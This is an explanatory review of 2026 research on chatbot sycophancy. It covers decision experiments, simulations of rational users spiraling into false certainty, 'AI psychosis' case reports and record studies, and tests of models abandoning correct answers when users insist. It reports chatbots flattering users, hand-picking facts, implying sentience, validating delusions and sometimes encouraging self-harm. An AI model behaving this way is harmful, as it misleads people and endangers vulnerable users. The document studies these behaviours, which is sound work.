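Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people make more extreme decisions with an agreeable chatbot than without one. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes but causes inflation. Most of the decisions involved real money.

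For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to make their final decision immediately or to discuss it first for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In one chatbot condition, the chatbot imitated ChatGPT's ordinary style. In the other, it was also instructed to help people feel confident in their initial leaning. Everyone went through all three conditions across the ten decisions.

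The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it agreed with users more than it disagreed. If users had taken these considerations at face value, those who leaned towards generosity would have become more generous and those who leaned towards keeping the money would have kept more.

The ordinary chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, the two sides ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. With it, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by about the same amount. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It grew by a marginally significant amount in only one, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

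Extra sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit of the conversation. When 77% of the considerations supported the user, the gap between people was almost the same as with no chatbot, and no wider.

Few experts had expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that they drew the experts' attention to sycophancy before asking for the prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

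The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, those who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. People also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts. People can still learn from an adviser they know to be a flatterer. If a friend who usually calls everyone's cooking "delicious" says yours is "quite nice", you can infer that something went wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann think chatbot users make a similar correction, so flattery misleads them mainly when there is more of it than they expect. People who used AI at least weekly did move towards the middle more than others, as this theory predicts, but frequent users may differ in other ways.

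Moving towards the middle is not always an improvement. How much to give a stranger is a matter of values, and a chatbot that moves generous and selfish people closer together may make their choices more alike without making them better. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even on questions with no correct answer. The gain in accuracy is the better evidence that the chatbot helped, but it comes from the minority of tasks where accuracy can be measured.

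### Do people want to be flattered?

If users prefer flattery, competition could lead developers to supply more of it. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again, and they warn that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. But their participants were comparing agreement with disapproval, and people who prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one may not want more flattery than their current chatbot gives them.

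Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version, two flattering ones and one that put accuracy first. Users rated the accuracy-first version lowest, giving it an average of 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

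The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. If so, developers could fix the problem by improving the chatbot's tone, without making it less accurate. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the accuracy-first version added more words than those with the milder flattering version, but the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

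In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that people want more flattery than the ordinary chatbot gives them.

Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a romantic or relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it or a popular model with its default settings. Lee reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, though nobody tested what they had learned. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully, which Hall and Hart take as a sign that they were thinking harder.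 The default model had similar effects to the validating one.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore prefer agreement to more impartial advice, perhaps because they are looking for comfort. Several of the LGBTQ+ people interviewed for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) valued a chatbot's validation because they had no comparable support from other people. Others disliked it, and one complained that chatbots act as a "yes man".

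All these results fit the idea that people dislike being contradicted but want only a limited amount of flattery, and that ordinary chatbots already provide about as much as most users want. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as their extra-sycophantic chatbot. They found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. Competition therefore seems unlikely to make sycophancy much worse, but it also gives developers little reason to make their chatbots more critical.

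### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what agreeable chatbots are compared with. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of an agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one. A difference between agreeable and challenging chatbots does not mean that agreement made people surer than they were before.

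Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern. People's opinions grew stronger in 26% to 28% of discussions with the ordinary version and the two flattering ones, compared with 19% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first. The accuracy-first version also reduced people's confidence in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary version, though that difference was less certain after they adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

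If criticism is mainly what changes people's judgment, the main harm of an agreeable chatbot is that people miss a chance to reconsider. How much that matters depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel and hears that he is right loses something if he would have talked to a frank friend instead, but may lose very little if he would have brooded alone.

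The experiments also measured different outcomes. People lose nothing by saying they were right in an argument, whereas most of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made affected how much money they received. People may give in to flattery more readily when they have nothing to lose. But this probably explains only a small part of the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the best decision lay on the side they had leaned towards, and the ordinary chatbot did not move the two sides' views apart on that question either.

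The subject of the conversation probably matters more. A chatbot discussing a tax bill or an investment can see the whole problem and add facts the user has overlooked. In a quarrel, it gets only one side, from the person with the strongest reason to leave things out. It can still ask what the other person would say, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. People also care more about having behaved well towards a friend than about the price of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

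Chatbots may also flatter more on such subjects. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. So Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which most decisions were about money, may understate the problem for people who confide in a chatbot.

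Months of chatbot use may also affect people differently from a few minutes of it. Friends can correct a one-sided view of a quarrel, but only if people still talk to them about it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem with an agreeable chatbot felt less need to talk it through further than people who had used a neutral one (0.26 standard deviations). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (0.18 standard deviations). Over the three weeks, users of the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, users of the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family.

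## Can agreement make even a rational person wrongly certain?

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots last a few minutes, too short to show what months of agreement might do. Some researchers have therefore used mathematics to work out how a perfectly rational user's beliefs would change over a long conversation. If even she would become sure of something false, laziness and wishful thinking can't fully explain why people become wrongly certain. Results differ between the models, mainly because the researchers make different assumptions about what the user knows about the chatbot.

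### Five true facts

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief rationally, multiplies a person's odds that an idea is true by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the idea is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a herbal supplement improves memory, when it actually does nothing. She tells a chatbot that she has high hopes for it, and the chatbot replies with five separate facts, all true, such as a small trial with a good result. Each fact seems twice as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. Her odds start at 1 to 1 and double five times, reaching 32 to 1, so she is now about 97% sure that it works.

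Her arithmetic is right if the five facts are a fair sample of the evidence. But the chatbot may have picked them because she sounded hopeful. If scientists have run hundreds of studies, some will look encouraging by chance, and a chatbot that searches for five encouraging facts will find them whether or not the supplement works. A user who knows the chatbot searches this way learns nothing from the five facts. She multiplies her odds by 1 and stays at 50%, although she has read the same true facts and followed the same rule as the first user.

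### A simulated conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this reasoning to a whole conversation. In their model, a user wants to know which of two answers is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. In each round, she states one of the two opinions with a probability equal to her belief in it, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then privately receives two pieces of evidence, like the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one. The user and the chatbot both know these percentages, but neither knows the answer. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence to the user, who updates her belief before the next round.

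The chatbot's sycophancy is the share of rounds in which it makes whichever claim will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. In the other rounds, it picks one of its two items at random and reports it truthfully. It is not set up to steer her toward an answer chosen in advance. The user assumes that every report is an honest random pick.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60 divided by 40), so she reaches 99% once reports for the false answer outnumber those for the true one by 12.

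They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Such a run of misleading evidence happens in fewer than 1% of conversations when the chatbot never tries to please. The rate is already significantly higher when the chatbot tries to please in 10% of rounds, and reaches 50% when it does so in every round. At that level, the chatbot's reports contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of whichever answer she happened to favour early on.

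Some of this harm comes from the false claims themselves. To separate their effect from that of agreement, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, in either direction. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every level, because its claims did not follow the user's opinions and so did not build on her early mistakes.

The loop requires the user and the chatbot to influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found evidence of this in the chat logs of people with delusional beliefs. A statistical model that let the chatbot's messages affect the user's later ones fitted the logs better than a model in which only the user influenced the chatbot. These conversations had already gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such loops occur.

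It is also unclear how sycophantic a simulated chatbot should be to be realistic. As an order-of-magnitude estimate, Chandra and colleagues cite tests that suggest a rate of 50% to 70% for leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models in those tests were sycophantic in 58% of cases but abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 15%.

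### Why true statements and warnings only partly help

A chatbot that is barred from making things up can still choose which true items to report. Suppose the user states the false opinion and the chatbot has two items, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Both point to the truth 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so in the other 64% of cases the chatbot has a true item that supports her. An honest random pick would support her only 40% of the time. If the chatbot always tries to please her, then she sees more evidence for the false answer than against it, even though most of the evidence favors the truth. The restriction helps because in the remaining 36% of cases the chatbot has to report something unwelcome. In the simulations, the restriction made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased.

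The simulated chatbot has only two items to choose from in each round. If it had ten, it would find at least one that supported the false opinion in more than 99% of rounds. A real chatbot can draw on far more facts, so on a well-studied subject the restriction may protect people less than the simulation suggests.

The other remedy is to warn the user. In this version of the model, she knows that the chatbot may be trying to please her but not how often. She begins by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then learns from how closely the reports follow her own statements. Spirals become much rarer, though they are still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when the true level of sycophancy is between 10% and 50%. The rate falls at levels of 60% and above because she soon notices a chatbot that nearly always agrees. A chatbot that tries to please her less often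 is harder to detect, and she has good reason to keep listening to it, since many of its reports are honest. Also limiting the chatbot to true statements makes this user more likely to spiral, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

The remaining danger is small for a rational person who correctly understands how a chatbot might choose its evidence. If she starts out 50% sure, she will become 99% sure of the false answer at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. The rate can be higher at some of those levels. The 50% rate of false certainty applies only to a user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is honest. That user reasons as an "ideal Bayesian" but starts from a false belief about her source. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million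 people.

They compare the informed user to a judge who knows exactly how a prosecutor operates. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor then designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she considers each of the 60 to be 50% likely to be guilty and convicts them all. The prosecutor has led her to convict 30 innocent people, but he has not made her overconfident, because she correctly believes that each conviction has a 50% chance of being right.

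### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion about a less sycophantic chatbot. It gives examples that would be typical if the user's idea were right, rather than picking the most flattering evidence.

Suppose 100 people each give idea A a 60% chance and idea B a 40% chance, and about 60 ask about A and 40 about B. Each gets evidence typical of a world in which the idea they asked about is true, and mistakes it for evidence about the real world. If they keep asking about the same idea, about 60 people become almost certain of A and 40 almost certain of B. Average belief in A is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing. But nearly everyone is now certain, and at least 40 people are certain of something false. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays where it started as long as people voice ideas in proportion to how much they believe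 them.

They tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and to test it with sequences like 8-10-12. These fit both rules, so they seemed to confirm the guess.

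In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from GPT-5.1. After each sequence they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly gave people one of five versions of the chatbot:

- A confirming version chose sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "rising by two".
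- A disconfirming version chose sequences that broke the guess but obeyed the rule, such as 2-8-14.
- A random version used a preset list of even numbers and ignored the guess.
- An ordinary version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.
- An agreeable version had instructions to praise the person's thinking, but none about sequences.

With random sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 14.1% for the disconfirming version, 11.8% for the agreeable one, 8.4% for the confirming one and 5.9% for the ordinary one. Average confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary version and by 10 with the confirming one, although very few of these people were right. It fell by 21 points with the disconfirming version and by 57 with random sequences. Most people had guessed wrong, so a fall in confidence was usually an improvement.

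People found the rule much more often with random sequences than with the ordinary chatbot, and this would still be true if everyone who dropped out had failed to find it. Dropout was higher in the random condition, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. Praise does not seem to have been the problem, since people did no worse with the agreeable version than with the ordinary one. The choice of examples probably mattered more.

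Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the ordinary chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one. This is less convincing for discovery rates, because they counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate.

The experiment had no comparison group working without a chatbot. Wason's participants chose confirming sequences for themselves, so people might have done just as badly alone as with the ordinary chatbot. Participants also had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was fitting its examples to their guesses, and the median participant spent under six minutes on the study. The results show that people can fail to correct for a slant they don't expect, but not how regular users respond to one they know well.

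### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in an appendix to their paper. They use it to explain why the ordinary chatbot in their experiment brought people's decisions closer together even though it favoured each person's leaning. In the model, the chatbot has some real information but shifts its answer towards the user's side. Users don't know the exact size of the shift in a given conversation, but they know its usual size and subtract that.

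Suppose Anna guesses that a tax bill will be $4,000 and Ben guesses $6,000. The chatbot's own estimate is $5,000, but it shifts its answer by $1,000 to match each person's guess, so it tells Anna $4,000 and Ben $6,000. If they expect this shift, both can work out the original estimate. If they then give that estimate and their own guess equal weight, Anna moves to $4,500 and Ben to $5,500, which halves the gap between them.

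If the chatbot shifts its answer by $2,000 instead, Anna hears $3,000 and Ben hears $7,000. They still subtract only $1,000, so each returns to their original guess and the gap stays the same. With a shift of $3,000, they would move further apart. Only the unexpected part of the slant does harm, so a naive user, who expects less slant than there is, benefits less from an ordinary chatbot.

This fits the experiment, in which extra sycophancy cancelled most of the convergence and frequent AI users converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for people who used AI less than weekly. However, the model explains results its authors already had, which is less impressive than predicting new ones.

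The model also assumes that people can always recover the honest estimate. Anna can correct a number that is $1,000 too low, but the woman reading about the supplement can't learn anything from five facts that the chatbot would have found in any case. Discounting them only protects her from false certainty.

Companies may have reason to keep the slant even if users know about it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that gains nothing from agreement itself but wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as on the topics it advertises. The user knows the company's policy for turning the chatbot's estimates into answers. If she checks every answer equally often, the best policy is to exaggerate, because a well-informed chatbot's answers would differ more from what she expected. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently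 more often than unsurprising ones, the best policy makes some answers sycophantic, because she checks agreeable answers less often.

### How to tell which model is right

The crucial assumption is about how users think a chatbot chooses what to tell them. They can become certain of almost anything if they take its evidence as a representative sample, but knowing its usual slant makes them fairly safe from false certainty.

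Many real users probably discount the slant, but not by enough, and small errors can add up. Suppose the woman reading about the supplement treats each hand-picked fact as 1.2 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, when she should ignore it. After five facts, her confidence that it works rises from 50% to 71%, and after 25 it reaches 99%. Discounting that works reasonably well in a four-minute conversation could still lead to false certainty over several weeks, unless she grows more suspicious of the chatbot over time.

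Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether people discount flattery when told to expect it. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always treated the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

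This result is weak evidence against the discounting model. Everyone had the same agreeable chatbot, so we don't know how much it influenced people and therefore how much influence a warning could have removed. In the earlier experiment that included a neutral chatbot, one agreeable conversation did not make people blame the other person more. The estimates also allow for the banners having reduced how right people felt by up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

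A more direct test would give two groups the same facts but different, truthful explanations of how they were selected. Researchers could tell one group that a computer had drawn five facts at random, and the other that a chatbot had searched for facts supporting their view. If people properly discount evidence selected to support their view, confidence should rise in the first group and barely change in the second. If it rises equally in both, they are treating selected evidence as a fair sample.

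Researchers would need to follow people through many conversations about questions with known answers to find out whether they learn from experience how much to discount a chatbot's agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's model implies that a steady slant toward agreement should do less harm as people get used to it, and that a sudden increase should mislead them until they adjust. If people never learn to discount the slant, those who start on opposite sides should become more certain and move further apart for as long as it continues.

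## Can long conversations detach a person from reality?

After months of talking to a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot was conscious and its makers might erase it. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". Chat logs leave little doubt that chatbots have encouraged such beliefs. It is much less clear how often this happens, or whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

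### What "AI psychosis" means

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, seeing or hearing things that aren't there, and disorganised thought and speech. Doctors diagnose illnesses that involve it, such as schizophrenia, but "AI psychosis" is not one of them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use LLMs, uses the term to describe reports in which psychotic symptoms, particularly delusions, appeared or got worse while someone was using a chatbot. A doctor can use the term without assuming a cause. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

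*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the trouble starts when a person's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's faults. For example, a man who is isolated and sleeping badly might ask whether a run of coincidences means something. A sycophantic chatbot may agree that it does, and may also invent a supporting fact. Chandra and colleagues' simulation showed that a similar loop can mislead even a perfectly rational user, but it did not model illness.

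A chatbot can also feature in a delusion without having encouraged it. A patient who believes ChatGPT is spying on him, for example, may never have used it. People with psychosis have long drawn on the technology around them in their delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients with schizophrenia who believed an "influencing machine" was acting on them, for instance through invisible wires connected to the bed.

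Psychiatrists have therefore proposed categories for the part a chatbot plays. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, use four:

- A **catalyst** brings on new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy.
- An **amplifier** makes existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas.
- A **coauthor** develops a harmful story with the user, message by message.
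- An **object** is what the delusion is about.

A doctor has to know whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first to tell whether the chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier, and the order is often hard to establish. People in early mania sleep little and have racing thoughts, so someone in that state might well message a chatbot all night. The chatbot would seem to his family to have caused the breakdown, even if he was messaging it because he was already ill.

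### Three patients

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department in Britain. For a week she had had cold symptoms, gone without sleep, and been confused and behaving bizarrely. She had delusions of grandeur, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

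The timing and content of her symptoms both point to the chatbot as a cause, since the messages and the symptoms both involved ancestors and special powers. But she also had a low fever and a fast heartbeat, and her doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness. A week without sleep can also cause hallucinations by itself. The chatbot may have shaped the content of her delusions without causing them.

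*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a patient whose illness clearly began before his heavy chatbot use. A 19-year-old man believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication, but after six weeks he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

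*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin attributed his mania mainly to substance use. They had excerpts from his conversations with the chatbot, which had backed up his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he was getting. That could do serious harm whatever started the episode, because someone already suspicious of doctors then has a patient, articulate source of advice that contradicts them.

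### What medical records show

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched a regional psychiatric service's records for such cases and described the results in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the group screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that these words appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients.

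Using a chatbot seemed to have made things worse for 38 of these patients, most often by strengthening their delusions. Other patients had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that may have worsened. Some seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Thirty-eight out of 54,000 patients is about 1 in 1,400. This probably underestimates how many patients chatbots harmed, because staff can only record chatbot use that they hear about. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". But 38 out of 126 would greatly overestimate the share of chatbot-using patients who come to harm, because staff are more likely to record chatbot use that worries them.

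Bergson and colleagues did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. Of those patients, they looked only at the ones with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, or about 1 in 7,700 of all the patients. The rate is lower than in Denmark partly because the Danish researchers also counted other kinds of harm.

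The Vanderbilt researchers classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in only three and a coauthor in none. One case fitted no category. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned ordinary chatbot use. A chatbot can still amplify an existing illness in a first episode, because first episodes often follow milder symptoms, and 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable when a psychotic illness is just beginning. But the difference between the groups may also arise because doctors ask new patients more questions about recent behaviour.

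Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the model may not be the reason. More than half of the study period came after the release, and during that time many more people began using chatbots and many more doctors heard about AI psychosis.

### Inside the conversations

Medical notes usually record that a patient used a chatbot but omit what it said. Moore and colleagues obtained the complete chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers listed 28 things to look for, had an AI model label each message, and checked a sample of the labels themselves.

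About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and about half involved discussions of whether AI was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs. In over a third of their messages, the chatbots told the user that he or his ideas were very significant, for example by describing an idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In about a fifth, they implied that they were conscious or had feelings, which happened at least once in 18 of the 19 logs.

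When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people may have sent them because they were already deeply involved.

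One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, felt obliged to kill its employees, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Across all the logs, users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of them. The paper is inconsistent about how often they encouraged violence, giving a third in one place and 17% in another.

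These logs are the best evidence that chatbots have fed people's delusions, because readers can see it happen in them. But they don't show which of the chatbots' habits caused the harm, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt harmed, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Other heavy users might have received just as much flattery without serious harm. To identify the harmful habits, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of similar people who stayed well.

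### How many people?

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at 560,000 people a week.

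Many people have psychotic illnesses whether or not they use chatbots. The World Health Organization has estimated that about 1 in 300 people have schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, more than 2.6 million of them would have schizophrenia, without counting bipolar disorder or any other cause of psychosis. The number of users showing signs of psychosis could therefore be as high as 560,000 even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. This doesn't rule out harm, because nobody knows what share of people with these illnesses would reveal them to a chatbot in an ordinary week.

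The estimate is also shaky. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will flag 0.07% of users, more than two-fifths of them wrongly. Moore and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale when two of them read the 133 messages that their AI model had labelled as violent thoughts and agreed with the label for only 82.

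In judging whether chatbots cause psychosis, new cases matter more than existing ones. A reasonable estimate is that about 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one each year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would be having long conversations with ChatGPT at the time. We should therefore expect even hundreds of striking case reports whether or not chatbots cause psychosis.

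*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a broader estimate. The researchers used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the user could come away with distorted beliefs, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or act against their own values. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. In some of the conversations rated severe, Claude had validated elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". The researchers found evidence of actual distortion in 0.048% of conversations, including some in which users adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them.

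Most of these users were probably not psychotic, since a person can believe a conspiracy theory without being ill. But users in the study gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which is one reason the problem might persist. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed.

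The percentages from Bergson and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic are all small, but they measure different things and can't confirm one another. Bergson and colleagues counted patients over more than three years, OpenAI counted users in a single week and individual messages, and Anthropic counted conversations. It is therefore hard to see how Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% could converge with OpenAI's estimates, as they say it does.

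### Will a chatbot give in if the user keeps insisting?

A person with a delusion may bring it up hundreds of times, so a chatbot that is right at first can still do harm if it later agrees. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of this by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports*. They repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", 50 times to seven models in a single conversation. People who did not know which model had written a response then judged whether it affirmed the falsehood.

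The rate of affirming falsehoods ranged from 0.08% of responses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. It was 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and under 1.5% for the other four models. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements on the first presentation and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. In some conversations it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. An average could understate this problem, because a user who wants agreement can stop when he gets it.

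The researchers also argued with the models, using 33 prompts that escalated from mild disagreement to insults. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its responses to these prompts. Some of its replies were sarcastic, though, and the people judging them often disagreed about whether to take them literally. When the researchers showed models their own false answers from the repetition test in a new conversation, four of the seven models corrected all of them. So the pressure of the conversation, rather than a lack of knowledge, probably caused those errors. A user who is unsure about something a chatbot said late in a long chat can check it the same way, by showing it to the chatbot in a new conversation.

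All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) discusses more recent evidence from a UNESCO and University College London report. Its researchers objected to correct answers about climate change from 15 models, and every model abandoned a significant share of its correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The report names only two of the models, so readers can't tell how their own chatbot did. Illingworth ran a similar test in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave way.

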